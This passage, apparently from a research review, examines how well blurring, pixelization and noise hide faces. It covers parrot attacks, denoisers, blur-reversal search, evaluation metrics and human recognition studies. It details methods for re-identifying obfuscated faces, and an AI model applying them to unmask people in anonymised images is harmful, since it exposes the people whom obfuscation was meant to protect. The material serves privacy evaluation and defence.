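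The final stage of training also made the results more consistent. When Yao and colleagues restored each picture 16 times, the standard deviation of the angle was 3.3 degrees before that stage and 1.7 after it. Consistency is useful for restoring a family photograph but could be a drawback for identification, since Revelio depends on a few lucky restorations among many, and a model that always draws the same wrong face would not produce any.

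Yao and colleagues also showed that evidence from outside the picture can improve a restoration. They gave one version of their system a written description of each face. The angle was 61 degrees with no description, 54 with one based on the clear photograph, and 59 with one based on the damaged picture. The small gain from the damaged picture is consistent with the rule that processing cannot add information, because the network that wrote the descriptions had its own prior about faces. A description with deliberate mistakes gave a worse result than no description, at 64 degrees.

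Clear photographs of the same person help far more. *IConFace* tested its model on severely damaged faces with zero to three such photographs, and measured the output's similarity to the true face on a scale where identical embeddings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

| Clear photographs supplied | Similarity, severe damage | Similarity, moderate damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0.627 |
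| One | 0.665 | 0.762 |
| Two | 0.703 | 0.793 |
| Three | 0.720 | 0.806 |

With severe damage and no other photograph of the person, the restored face hardly resembled them, although the model was among the best at producing realistic faces. Adding one photograph produced most of the improvement. With moderate damage, the image retained much of the person's identity, and extra photographs helped less.

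They helped with small marks too. The researchers listed 167 moles, scars and similar features visible in both the true photograph and another picture of the person, and the model reproduced 160 of them. These came from the less severely damaged sets.

A model of this kind cannot identify anyone by itself, because its user must first choose whose photographs to supply. Its training rewards similarity to both those photographs and the true face, and all of these tests used genuine photographs of the right person. If an attacker supplied a suspect's photographs instead, the restored face would probably resemble the suspect whether or not the suspect was in the blurred picture.

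## Attacks that need no denoiser

An attacker with clear photographs of the suspects doesn't have to restore an obfuscated face to identify it. The parrot attack obfuscates the photographs in the same way and matches the face against the results. Another kind of attack restores the picture by calculation, without a network that has learned what faces look like. Comparing both with denoising shows how much of a denoiser's success depends on what it has learned about faces.

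### Parrot recognition in 2003

Newton and colleagues tested Eigenfaces, the standard recognition algorithm of the time, on FERET, a US Army collection of photographs of volunteers. Eigenfaces describes each face as an average face plus varying amounts of standard patterns of light and shade, then compares those amounts between faces. The researchers altered 200 faces and matched them against clear photographs (the naive attack). They then altered the clear photographs and the training pictures in the same way and tried again (the parrot attack).

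| Alteration | Naive | Parrot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Black bar over the eyes | 2% | 100% |
| Mask over the eyes and nose | 1% | 100% |
| Pixelization | 99% | 100% |
| Whole face black | 0% | 0% |

The design of the parrot test made its strong results almost inevitable. The gallery contained the same photographs as the test, and a fixed alteration always turns the same photograph into the same picture, so the correct match was exact. The test shows that the bar and the mosaic left 200 photographs distinguishable from one another, but not that they left a person recognisable in a different photograph.

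A third test showed how much depends on the recogniser. Newton and colleagues put random values in 9,000 of each picture's 13,266 pixels. Eigenfaces matched 1% of the noisy faces to a clear gallery but 70% of the clear faces to a noisy gallery, although the pictures held the same information in both cases.

In *Integrating Utility into Face De-Identification*, Gross, Airoldi and colleagues used different photographs in the gallery and the test. Even with the naive attack, Eigenfaces was almost always right on pictures 81 pixels wide with 9-pixel mosaic cells. It was still right about 70% of the time with 15-pixel cells, which leave only five or six across the face. Modern networks do far worse in a naive attack on mosaics that coarse, probably in part because they rely more on fine detail, while Eigenfaces compares broad patterns of light and shade, which survive averaging. FERET's photographers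 also kept the lighting and background constant, which made the broad patterns unusually reliable.

Newton and colleagues had guided their parrot attack by hand. *Model-Based Face De-Identification* (Gross, Sweeney and colleagues, 2006) described two fully automatic attacks on pixelized faces, one of them a parrot attack.

### Neural networks trained on mosaics in 2016

In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov used neural networks for the parrot attack. They trained a new network for each kind and strength of obfuscation, and each network learned on its own which features distinguished people. The attack assumes that the attacker has labelled clear photographs of everyone who might be in the picture, as the operator of a social network would, and can obfuscate them the same way as the picture.

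They used two collections of faces, AT&T and FaceScrub. The AT&T collection has ten greyscale photographs of each of 40 people, at 92 by 112 pixels. Eight of each person's photographs were used for training and two for testing. They could still download 66,033 FaceScrub photographs of 530 celebrities, which they converted to greyscale and scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, keeping ten of each person for the test. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the network's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right name is among its first five guesses.

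| Obfuscation | AT&T, top-1 | AT&T, top-5 | FaceScrub, top-1 | FaceScrub, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.50% | 12.50% | 0.19% | 0.94% |
| None | 95.00% | 100% | 75.49% | 86.06% |
| Mosaic, 2-pixel cells | 95.00% | 100% | 71.53% | 83.74% |
| Mosaic, 4-pixel cells | 96.25% | 100% | 69.91% | 82.08% |
| Mosaic, 8-pixel cells | 95.00% | 98.75% | 65.25% | 79.13% |
| Mosaic, 16-pixel cells | 96.25% | 98.75% | 57.56% | 72.23% |
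| YouTube's face blur | 57.75% | 85.75% | – | – |

The AT&T test was too easy to reveal much about mosaics, since one about six cells wide made no difference. It had only 80 photographs, so the gap between 95% and 96.25% is a single picture. The FaceScrub results are more informative. The coarsest mosaic, 14 cells across, lowered top-1 accuracy by about a quarter but still left it about 300 times better than guessing. Top-5 accuracy matters when the attacker knows something else about the person, such as the town where the photograph was taken, that helps them choose among five names.

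McPherson and colleagues treated YouTube's blur as a black box. They turned the AT&T photographs into videos, uploaded them and had YouTube blur the faces. The blur shifted from frame to frame even though the photographs did not move, so they took five frames of each. The 57.75% comes from 400 frames of only 80 photographs. They themselves could not identify the blurred faces.

They also reproduced a newspaper photograph of a police raid, with the officers' faces pixelized into cells of about 12 pixels, and noted that their network could recognize faces with 16-pixel cells. That comparison works only if the faces are the same size. A face 224 pixels wide is 14 cells across with 16-pixel cells, but a face 60 pixels wide is only five cells across with 12-pixel cells.

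Later parrot attacks worked on coarser images and larger groups of people. Hao and colleagues identified most FaceScrub faces from mosaics only eight or nine cells across, and Zhai and colleagues identified about half of heavily blurred faces among 6,084 people.

Random noise is a greater obstacle. Croft and colleagues trained a recognition network on faces obfuscated with differentially private noise and compared it with the same network trained on clear faces. With light noise, the network trained on noisy faces did better. This advantage shrank as they added noise by lowering the privacy parameter ε, and below roughly ε = 300 the network trained on clear faces did better. That threshold applies to their noise method and datasets, so it isn't comparable with the ε = 3 in Parnami and colleagues' test of DP-Pix. A likely explanation is that each very noisy training picture contains so little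 information about the person that the network starts to learn the noise. Reilly and Fan's parrot attack on DP-Pix also lost accuracy as ε fell.

### Reversing a blur by search

Mahloujifar and colleagues restored blurred pictures without training a network to do it. Their attack looks for a picture which, when the same software blurs it again, comes out like the published one:

x* = argminₓ ‖y − G(x, p)‖

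Here y is the published picture, G is the blurring software and p its settings. The search starts from random noise, blurs it, measures the difference from y, adjusts every pixel to reduce that difference, and repeats thousands of times.

A picture with two pixels shows why this can work. Suppose the pixels are 60 and 140, and the blur gives each one three quarters of its own value plus a quarter of its neighbour's. The published values are then 80 and 120. No other pair of pixel values produces those two numbers, so a search that matches them has found the original. Rounding can shift each published value by up to half a level, in which case the recovered pixels can be off by up to one level.

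Rounding also makes the search harder, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded result the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust the pixel. Mahloujifar and colleagues solved this by ignoring the rounding when choosing a direction but including it when computing the blurred picture. Their attacker knows the exact blurring code, its settings, and which part of the picture is blurred.

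They measured success using models trained only on clear pictures to read digits or licence plates. The table compares these with models trained directly on obfuscated digits, which amounts to a parrot attack.

| Pictures | Obfuscation | Read correctly as published | After the search | By a model trained on obfuscated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Weaker blur | 56.77% | 84.22% | 84% |
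| House numbers | Stronger blur | 29.57% | 55.41% | 72% |
| House numbers | 4 by 4 mosaic | 25.87% | 25.88% | 55.07% |
| Handwritten digits | Weaker blur | 47.8% | 79.82% | 97.58% |
| Handwritten digits | Stronger blur | 12.94% | 58.82% | 95.75% |
| Handwritten digits | 4 by 4 mosaic | 23.5% | 23.43% | 83.54% |
| Licence-plate characters | Weaker blur | 35% | 88% | – |
| Licence-plate characters | Stronger blur | 26% | 60% | – |
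| Licence-plate characters | 4 by 4 mosaic | 24.6% | 24.6% | – |

Some of these scores are close to what the models get when each picture is reduced to a single colour. When Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced each house-number picture with its average colour, the model still scored 19.6%, presumably because some digits are more common than others. The plate reader scored 22% on single-colour plates, which they attribute to its training on European plates with a fixed structure. So on both datasets, the 4 by 4 mosaic left little that a model trained on clear pictures could use.

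The plate blurs have a radius of only a fiftieth or a fortieth of the picture's diagonal, compared with a tenth or a seventh for single digits. But a plate is several characters wide, so the blur is larger relative to each character than to the whole picture.

None of these figures is a re-identification rate. Mahloujifar and colleagues show a few restored faces as illustrations, but for ethical reasons they did not measure whether anyone could be identified from them. The results for digits don't carry over to faces, which are much harder to tell apart. Relative to picture width, the weaker blur on single digits is nearly three times as strong as Zhai and colleagues' heavy blur. After this blur, even a black-and-white pattern that repeats four times across the picture varies by only about a quarter of a grey level, too little to survive rounding reliably. Enough detail remains to tell a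 3 from a 7, but the experiment did not test whether enough remains to tell two people apart.

On house numbers with the weaker blur, the model trained on obfuscated pictures did as well as the search. In every other comparison it beat the search by 17 to 60 percentage points. Mahloujifar and colleagues consider this attack less realistic because it needs labelled obfuscated examples. But the attacker they assume has the exact obfuscation software, and could use it to make these examples from any labelled clear pictures. Such pictures are easy to find for digits, but for faces the attacker needs photographs of the right people, which is a real obstacle.

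Their results for handwritten digits closely match those of McPherson and colleagues nine years earlier. Networks trained on 4 by 4 mosaics correctly classified 83.42% of the digits in 2016 and 83.54% in 2025. For 2 by 2 mosaics, the figures were 52.13% and 51.16%. This suggests that both studies came close to the limit of what can be recovered from those mosaics.

### Why the search fails on mosaics

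The search did not make pixelized pictures any more readable. However, Todt and colleagues found that pixelization of faces could be partly reversed, and Hao and colleagues' denoiser clearly helped with fine mosaics.

The two-pixel example explains the difference. Pixelization replaces 60 and 140 with their average, 100. A search that starts from 80 and 120, or from 100 and 100, already matches the published picture, so it changes nothing. A search that starts from 90 and 130 lowers both pixels by 10 and stops at 80 and 120. The mosaic doesn't determine how far apart the two pixels should be, so the search keeps whatever difference it started with. Over many random starts these differences average out, and the result is the mosaic again.

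A denoiser can use its prior to choose which pixel in the pair to make darker. If the surrounding cells look like the edge of an eyebrow, and such edges are usually dark on the left in the training faces, the denoiser will make the left pixel darker. Coarser cells provide much less information for this choice, and Hao and colleagues' denoiser gained little from them.

Unlike the search, the denoiser also smooths away the hard edges between cells, which are rare in the images used to train a recogniser for clear faces. This smoothing may account for some of the denoiser's gain on fine mosaics.

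A search can also include a prior, as PULSE's does, but PULSE's general prior about faces was not enough to identify anyone in Zhai and colleagues' test.

Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that pixelization protects privacy if the cells are coarse enough. Their search can't support that conclusion for faces, because pixelization defeats that kind of attack most easily. Hao and colleagues' parrot attack still identified between 32% and 41% of faces from mosaics about as coarse as 4 by 4. Their denoise-first attack identified about 1%, so that attack alone would have made such mosaics look safe.

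### When restoring the face first pays off

The parrot attack does better than denoising first when the attacker can retrain a recogniser on many labelled photographs of each candidate, as in Hao and colleagues' test, but denoising first usually does better if only a ready-made recogniser is available, as in Todt and colleagues' test. The retrained recogniser learns directly which differences between the candidates remain after obfuscation. A denoiser has to turn those differences into facial detail that a recogniser for clear faces can use, and it mostly fails on coarse mosaics.

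Denoising is more flexible, though, because a denoiser trained once on strangers works with any gallery of clear photographs. A recogniser trained to sort obfuscated pictures into 530 names needs further training to identify anyone else.

Denoising may also help against heavy noise if the attacker has few photographs of each person. Croft and colleagues found that training a recogniser on very noisy faces can be worse than not adapting it at all. A denoiser can learn to remove noise by training on photographs of strangers, which are plentiful. Croft and colleagues did not include a denoiser in their comparison, so this remains a prediction.

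An attack with a strong enough prior can also outperform the parrot attack. Revelio did so on heavily blurred faces, although the parrot attack easily beat Todt and colleagues' simple denoiser.

Attackers can also combine the two approaches. Sarwar, Rinner and Cavallaro (2018), in *Concealing the identity of faces in oblique images*, studied blurred faces in simulated drone photographs, using a recogniser that decided whether two pictures showed the same person. They reversed the blur with an inverse filter, which needs no training on faces. Comparing the restored faces with clear gallery photographs worked less well than comparing them with gallery photographs that had also been blurred and restored. The filter leaves distortions in the restored faces, so they are easier to match when the gallery has the same distortions. Restoring the gallery might also help with a denoiser, but Todt and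 colleagues compared their restored faces only with clear and obfuscated galleries.

Denoising before recognition does worst where the obfuscation has removed a whole region or nearly all of the face, because the recognisers in Todt and colleagues' test handled missing detail better than wrong detail. When a bar hides the eyes, a recogniser may still rely on the nose and jaw. If a denoiser draws in convincing eyes, the recogniser uses them to identify the face, and they may match someone else's.

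## How such attacks are measured and compared

Published rates for identifying blurred faces range from 0% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers set up their tests. Wei and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on hiding faces for their comparison of twelve methods, and counted over 60 datasets and 20 measures of success. Two results are comparable only if their measures mean the same thing and the obfuscations are about equally strong.

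### What each measure captures

The re-identification rate is the measure closest to what an attacker wants, but researchers calculate it differently. Parnami and colleagues count correctly named photographs. Todt and colleagues calculate a rate for each person, then average over people and several recognisers. Averaging over recognisers understates the success of an attacker who can find out which one works best. If three recognisers name 60%, 30% and 30% of the faces, the average is 40%, but the attacker would use the first.

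The verification rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that count as a match. It depends on a threshold for how close two embeddings must be to match. Researchers set this threshold so that only a fixed share of pairs showing different people pass, such as one in 1,000. That share is the false-match rate.

A system that does well at verification may still do poorly at identification. At a false-match rate of one in 1,000, comparing a face with photographs of 40 strangers gives about a 4% chance of a false match. Comparing it with 6,000 strangers gives six false matches on average, and any of them could rank above the right person.

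Results also depend on which photograph the attacker compares with the obfuscated face. In *FairDeFace*, Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025) distinguish an attacker who has the original photograph from one who has a different photograph of the same person. Matching against the original is easier because the pose and lighting are identical, but an attacker who has the original seldom needs to attack the obfuscated copy.

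The embedding distance, or identity distance, needs no gallery. For the embeddings a and b of the restored face and the true one, it is

θ = arccos( a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) )

The angle depends on the network that computes the embeddings. Zhai and colleagues measure it with ArcFace but identify people with a different, open-source recogniser, so a restoration could improve the angle without making identification more accurate.

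Other measures compare pictures without regard to identity. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) converts the mean squared pixel error, MSE, into decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Under Zhai and colleagues' heavy blur, the blurred pictures score 19.38, a typical error of about 27 levels out of 255. Revelio's first restorations score 24.75, a typical error of about 15 levels.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares two pictures window by window. If m₁ and m₂ are the average brightnesses of a window in the two pictures, v₁ and v₂ the variances, cov the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero, then

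SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + c₁)(2cov + c₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(v₁ + v₂ + c₂))

Identical windows score 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares a neural network's responses to the two pictures, with weights chosen to match human judgements of similarity. A lower score means a closer match.

FID measures realism by comparing whole sets of pictures, so it does not measure whether each restored face belongs to the right person. If a program returned the true photographs in shuffled order, the FID would be perfect even though people were matched with the wrong faces.

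### Better pictures, same names

Zhai and colleagues' results for light blur show how much these measures can diverge from the re-identification rate. Higher is better for PSNR and SSIM, and lower is better for the next three columns.

| Picture | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Identity distance | FID | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, K = 37 | 22.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.32 | 148.2 | 38.1% |
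| Todt and colleagues' denoiser | 23.65 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 120.8 | 35.0% |
| GFP-GAN | 24.08 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 94.8 | 26.8% |
| DifFace | 25.30 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 78.1 | 37.1% |
| Revelio | 28.04 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 27.2 | 100% |

GFP-GAN and DifFace improved on the blurred pictures by all five measures, but neither produced the gain in recognition that those measures would suggest. Of the 97 test pictures, the recogniser correctly identified one fewer with DifFace and eleven fewer with GFP-GAN than it did with blurring alone. Chance could account for part of the drop with GFP-GAN.

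The reason is probably that identification depends on rank, meaning which face in the gallery is the closest match. A blurred face can be far from every face in the gallery and still be identified correctly because the right one is nearest. Restoring it can bring it much closer to the true face but closer still to a lookalike, which would then be named instead.

Pixel measures can also miss a real difference in identity. Under heavy blur, Revelio's restorations had a PSNR of 24.92 for strangers it correctly identified as absent from the gallery and 24.75 for people in the gallery. SSIM and LPIPS were also nearly equal, but the identity distance was 0.86 for those strangers and 0.71 for people in the gallery.

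### The reversibility score

Todt and colleagues summarise each obfuscation with a reversibility score, the gain from denoising relative to the rate on clear pictures. If D is the rate after denoising, N the rate of the naive attack and C the rate on clear pictures, the score is

R = (D − N) / C

For Parnami and colleagues' test, this gives 0.69 for blur at r = 2, 0.49 for noise at σ = 40 and 0.15 for 4-pixel mosaic cells. Dividing by C accounts for their recogniser identifying only 68.12% of the clear faces.

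The score measures what the denoiser added, so an obfuscation that never hid the faces well gets a low score. Hao and colleagues' 5-pixel blur scores about zero because the naive attack already identified 85.3% of the faces. The score can even rank two blurs in the wrong order. If Zhai and colleagues' recogniser were perfect on clear pictures, Revelio would give the light blur a reversibility of 0.62 and the heavy blur 0.96, although it identified more of the lightly blurred faces. Todt and colleagues themselves warn that reversibility and privacy are not the same thing. The identification rates used to calculate the score are more informative than the score alone.

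### Putting blur on one scale

Expressing σ as a share of the picture's width makes blurs in different studies roughly comparable, provided that σ is correct. Pillow's *Source code for PIL.ImageFilter* confirms that Parnami and colleagues' r = 2 means σ = 2 pixels, or 2.4% of the width. Calculating σ from the 5-pixel kernel width in their paper, using the rule in OpenCV and PyTorch, would instead give 1.1 pixels, or 1.3%.

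| Study | Setting | σ in pixels | Picture width | σ / width | People in gallery | Naive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | K = 15 | 2.6 | 128 | 2.0% | 530 | 21.9% |
| Todt and colleagues | K = 29 | 4.7 | 224 | 2.1% | 300 | – |
| Zhai and colleagues | K = 37 | 5.9 | 256 | 2.3% | 6,084 | 38.1% |
| Parnami and colleagues | r = 2 | 2.0 | 84 | 2.4% | 1,000 | 7.34% |
| Hao and colleagues | K = 35 | 5.6 | 128 | 4.4% | 530 | 0.9% |
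| Zhai and colleagues | K = 81 | 12.5 | 256 | 4.9% | 6,084 | 0.0% |

(The value for Todt and colleagues assumes that they used the usual rule for σ. They show their naive rate only on a chart.)

Blurs of 4% to 5% of the width defeated the naive attack in both studies that tried them. The lighter blurs differed in strength by at most a fifth, yet the naive attack's success rate was 7.34% in one test and 38.1% in another.

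Gallery size can't explain that gap, because the test with the higher rate had six times as many people. Sampling error can't either, since 37 correct names out of 97 gives a 95% interval of about 29% to 48%. Parnami and colleagues had a low rate even on clear pictures, but 7.34% is only 11% of that rate. The small size of their pictures probably mattered little, because a blur of 2.4% leaves only about 1% of the contrast in patterns that repeat 20 times across the picture, and an 84-pixel picture can show patterns twice as fine.

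The recogniser is a more likely cause. Parnami and colleagues used FaceNet and a trained classifier, while Zhai and colleagues used another network to find the nearest gallery face. Their gallery held many photographs of each test person, which may also have helped.

The crop is a third possibility. Parnami and colleagues used a face detector to crop and resize each face, but they don't say whether they did this before or after blurring. If they blurred the 84-pixel picture first and the face filled 60% of its width, the blur was about 4% of the face's width, close to the heavy blurs in the table. Zhai and colleagues' portraits also include hair and background, so a similar correction applies to them. Todt and colleagues' blur needs almost no correction, because they cropped each picture to the smallest square around the face before blurring it. No one has changed these factors one at a time,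 so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Counting cells across the face

For pixelization, the equivalent measure is the number of cells across the face. Reports often give one number without defining it. Todt and colleagues' setting of 16 means 16 cells across the face. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues use a level of 1/16 on pictures of the same size, which most likely means cells 16 pixels wide, or 14 cells across.

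| Cells across the picture | Study | Naive | Parrot | Clear pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Hao and colleagues | 20.8% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| 14 | Parnami and colleagues | 4.82% | – | 68.12% |
| 14 | McPherson and colleagues | – | 57.56% | 75.49% |
| 8 or 9 | Hao and colleagues | 0.3% | 64.3% | 89.0% |

Two studies tested recognisers on faces pixelated to 14 cells across. The recognisers identified about one face in twenty in one study and more than half in the other, but the studies used different attacks. Hao and colleagues ran both attacks on the same faces and found gaps of the same kind.

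Results also depend on whether a program saves the mosaic as hard-edged blocks or smoothly enlarges the low-resolution image. Todt and colleagues count smooth enlargement as a simple form of restoration, so a researcher who resizes a mosaic this way has already done some of the attacker's work.

### Gallery, training data and sample size

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) measured how gallery size affects the re-identification rate. They started with 1,000 people and repeatedly halved the group until three were left, drawing ten random groups at each size. The rate rose for every obfuscation as the group shrank, and for most it rose by more than the better odds of a correct guess would explain. A larger group is more likely to include someone who resembles the pictured person. Results also varied more between small groups, so a rate from a single small gallery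 partly reflects who happened to be in it.

The gallery pictures should be the same kind of image as the attacker gives the recogniser. Clear photographs work better for restored faces (49.2% against 27.1% in Todt and colleagues' test), and obfuscated ones usually work better for faces left obfuscated.

Results also depend on how much the attacker knows. Hanisch and colleagues borrow three levels of attacker knowledge from research on disguising voices. An ignorant attacker doesn't know that anyone has altered the data, a semi-informed attacker knows the method, and an informed attacker also knows its settings. Most of the rates for denoisers come from informed attackers, since the training and test pictures had the same blur. For Gaussian blur, knowing the settings may matter little in practice, because Zhai and colleagues could estimate the blur's strength from the picture.

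Testing an attack on people who also appear in its training data favours the attacker. In Zhai and colleagues' test set of 2,000 pictures, 1,388 of the 1,521 people also had pictures in the training set. This suits the attacker they study, who already has photographs of the victim, but would be misleading for one who has only a ready-made denoiser. The recogniser can also introduce overlap, because most tests use celebrities and a downloaded recogniser may have been trained on the same ones.

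Small test sets make the measured success rates uncertain. Revelio's 95.9% is 93 correct names out of 97 pictures, which gives a 95% interval of about 90% to 98%. The 97 pictures show only 50 people, and if the attack always succeeded or failed on all pictures of the same person, the interval would be about 87% to 99%. The naive attack scored zero under heavy blur, but its true success rate could still be nearly 4%.

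### The case for the strongest attacker

Hanisch and colleagues argue that researchers borrowed their obfuscation tests from face recognition, which has the opposite aim. Many people, poor pictures, and strangers who may be mistaken for someone in the gallery make a test harder for a recogniser but make it easier to hide a face. An obfuscation may therefore do well on such a test only because the test was easy. Hanisch and colleagues recommend a short list of distinct people, several recognisers, and training on obfuscated pictures. They argue that the short list is realistic because an attacker often has other clues that rule people out.

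Their blur results especially support retraining the recogniser. They used a 101-pixel kernel on 224-pixel faces, which by the usual rule would make σ 6.9% of the width, well above Zhai and colleagues' heavy blur. With obfuscated photographs in the gallery, every ready-made recogniser identified fewer than 30% of 1,000 people. After they retrained ArcFace on blurred photographs of 9,000 other people, it identified more than 60%.

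This result also narrows one practical advantage of denoising, because the retrained network, like a denoiser, learned from strangers. The attacker needed only some photographs of each candidate to blur for the gallery. Hanisch and colleagues did not run a denoiser on the same faces, so their experiment does not show which attack would work better. They prefer retraining as a more direct test of whether identifying information remains, while Todt and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote Hanisch's paper, argue for restoring the face first.

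No single recogniser was best on every kind of picture. Eigenfaces, an algorithm from the 1990s, did worst on clear faces but beat most of the modern networks on blur and DP-Pix. Training only on obfuscated pictures was not always best either. For DP Snow, which replaces at least half the pixels with grey, training worked better when a quarter of the pictures were clear. Croft and colleagues found a similar problem with very noisy training pictures.

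The recommendation to test on the people a recogniser has named most reliably needs care. Hanisch and colleagues found that, for groups of 15 to 500, choosing these people raised the average recognition rate by more than 10% over the best random group. Such a test estimates the risk to people who are easy to recognise, so it overstates the average risk. Some of them may also have been chosen because their photographs happened to be easy to recognise.

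An attack's re-identification rate is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because a better attack may exist. A high rate is therefore good evidence that an obfuscation fails, but a low rate is good evidence that it works only if the attack is strong.

### Common benchmarks and unequal protection

In response to the 60 datasets, Wei and colleagues propose UtilFace, the balanced collection on which they compared their twelve methods, and a single score, HiFD. The score combines privacy, picture quality and three kinds of usefulness, such as whether software can still estimate a person's age, gaze or pulse. It is a harmonic mean, so one low component reduces it sharply. With equal weights, four components of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give 0.35, compared with 0.74 for an ordinary average. In one example, a make-up method that left a face looking unchanged scored only 0.06.

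HiFD is a poor guide to denoisers, though, because its privacy component is the average embedding distance between each altered face and its original, with no attempt at restoration. The collection also has a drawback for testing denoisers, since some of its "originals" may already contain invented detail. Wei and colleagues enlarged low-resolution pictures with face restorers, including GFP-GAN.

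Abdulaziz, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2025), in *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection*, trained a classifier to detect 18 attributes, such as skin colour, age and type of clothing, and scored eleven methods by how much worse it did on protected pictures. Blurring the whole person scored in the same middle band as covering the person with a solid mask, which hides the face completely. The classifier could still use the surroundings, for example inferring medical clothing from hospital beds. The score is useful for judging what a scene reveals, but it can't replace a re-identification rate.

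In their survey of the field, Wei and colleagues set a stricter standard for privacy, under which an altered face should match neither the real person nor anyone else. A closed-set rate counts every misidentification as a success for the obfuscation, even though it may harm the person wrongly named.

An average can also hide unequal protection. If an attack identifies 5% of the faces in three equally large groups and 25% in a fourth, the overall rate is 10%. FairDeFace, by Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues, tests for such differences in more than 500 experiments with seven obfuscation methods, including pixelization, on face collections balanced by gender or race. One collection has 100 people in each of eight groups, with 25 pictures of each person. The experiments measure how often a method produces an obfuscated picture at all, how good the picture is, how well it resists attack and how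 many general features it preserves, and check whether each rate is equal across groups.

Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues found that groups that recognisers handle badly were not reliably better protected after obfuscation, and that results for Black men often showed strong bias in both recognition and obfuscation. The differences depended more on the obfuscation and the recogniser than on the dataset, although the dataset with the poorest images gave results that disagreed with the others.

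Some methods also failed to process many photographs, especially of Asian women and Black men, partly because the face detector missed the faces. Automatic blurring may leave a face uncovered for the same reason. FairDeFace does not include blur or a denoise-first attack, so it does not show whether a denoiser trained mostly on one group restores that group's faces better.

### Reading a claimed rate

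- Which attack produced the rate, and did the researchers adapt it to the obfuscation?
- What were the rates for guessing, for clear pictures and for the naive attack in the same test?
- How strong was the obfuscation relative to the face, as σ over width for blur or cells across for a mosaic?
- How many people were in the gallery, with how many pictures each, and could the pictured person be missing from it?
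- Had the denoiser or the recogniser trained on the people in the test?
- Did the attacker know the type and strength of the obfuscation?
- How many pictures and how many different people were in the test, and does the rate count pictures or people?
- Is there a separate rate for each demographic group?

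## How well people recognise obfuscated faces, and what happens outside the laboratory

Face-recognition software can only identify people in its gallery, but many obfuscated photographs reach the subject's friends, relatives and colleagues, who need no software to recognise them. Psychologists have tested what people can recognise in pixelated pictures since at least 1973.

### Recognising a familiar face

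People can recognise familiar faces from very little detail. In an experiment described in *Face Recognition by Humans* (Sinha, Balas and colleagues, 2006), viewers recognised more than half of the familiar faces they saw, without any hint about whom to expect, when each face was blurred to about the detail of a picture 7 pixels wide and 10 high. Recognition stopped improving at 19 by 27 pixels. By comparison, the recogniser in Parnami and colleagues' test named only 4.82% of faces correctly from mosaics 14 cells wide. Sinha and colleagues think people recognise heavily blurred faces by their overall arrangement. Eyebrows may also help, because they are large and dark enough to survive heavy degradation.

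Lander, Bruce and Hill (2001), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring on Masking the Identity of Familiar Faces*, showed volunteers short television clips of famous people with the face pixelated in one experiment and blurred in another. Viewers identified 55% of the people when the mosaic was 10 cells across the face and 78% when it was 20, according to Demanet, Dhont and colleagues (2007), in *Pixelating Familiar People in the Media*. Viewers also recognised moving faces better than still ones, so an obfuscation that works in a photograph may fail in a video.

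Demanet and colleagues then tested how much of a person an editor has to cover. They used head-and-shoulders photographs of 90 celebrities and 90 unknown people on a white background. They pixelated the face, the whole head or the entire person, with 8, 14 or 20 cells from ear to ear. The 36 viewers whose answers they analysed saw each picture for three seconds and had to say who it was, without a list of names to choose from. The researchers left out any celebrity whom a viewer could not recognise in the clear photograph.

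With only the face covered, viewers identified at least 45% of the celebrities, even at 8 cells. Hao and colleagues' naive attack identified 0.3% of faces from mosaics about that coarse, although the human viewers could also see hair and clothes. At 20 cells, the amount of the person covered by the mosaic made no difference. At 8 cells, covering the hair made identification much harder, and covering the shoulders made it slightly harder again. No combination prevented recognition completely. Viewers also gave a name to 7.8% of the unknown people, so even confident-sounding recognition of a pixelated face is sometimes wrong.

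Demanet and colleagues point out that journalists usually decide by eye whether a masked person is recognisable. Because journalists seldom know the person, they cannot judge whether a neighbour would recognise them.

### Why strangers do worse

Burton, Wilson and colleagues (1999), in *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video*, measured how much familiarity helps people recognise faces. They used footage from a cheap security camera at the entrance to a university psychology department. The footage was not obfuscated, but the faces in it showed little detail. Viewers watched clips of ten lecturers, then saw clear photographs of 20 lecturers and rated how sure they were that each had appeared. The viewers were 20 of the lecturers' own students, 20 students from other departments and 20 police officers with an average of 13.5 years' service. The lecturers' own students were very accurate. The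 other students did poorly, and the police officers did no better.

In a second experiment, 25 students who knew the lecturers tried to name them from edited clips. Covering the body, or breaking the lecturer's walk into seven still frames, made little difference. Covering the head with a black box made the students very inaccurate, although they could still see the lecturer's clothes, build and walk. Viewers in Demanet and colleagues' study got more help from hair and clothing, but the black box here covered the hair as well as the face.

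Strangers can do better when they have two pictures to compare. Li, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness and Users' Experience of Obfuscation as a Privacy-Enhancing Technology*, asked 271 people online to match a person in a group photograph to one of three ID photographs, or say that none matched. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

| Obfuscation | Correct with the face obfuscated | Correct with the whole body obfuscated |
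|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 77% |
| Pixelization | 72% | 67% |
| Blur | 64% | 67% |
| Solid box | 41% | 20% |

With a solid box over the face, viewers scored 41%, still better than guessing, probably because the ID photographs were full-length and they could compare the rest of the body. Seeing the clear face raised the score by 36 percentage points, to 77%. Blurring removed 13 of those points and pixelization only 5, a difference small enough to be chance. These figures apply to the blur and pixelization strengths Li and colleagues chose, and a coarser mosaic would presumably have hidden more.

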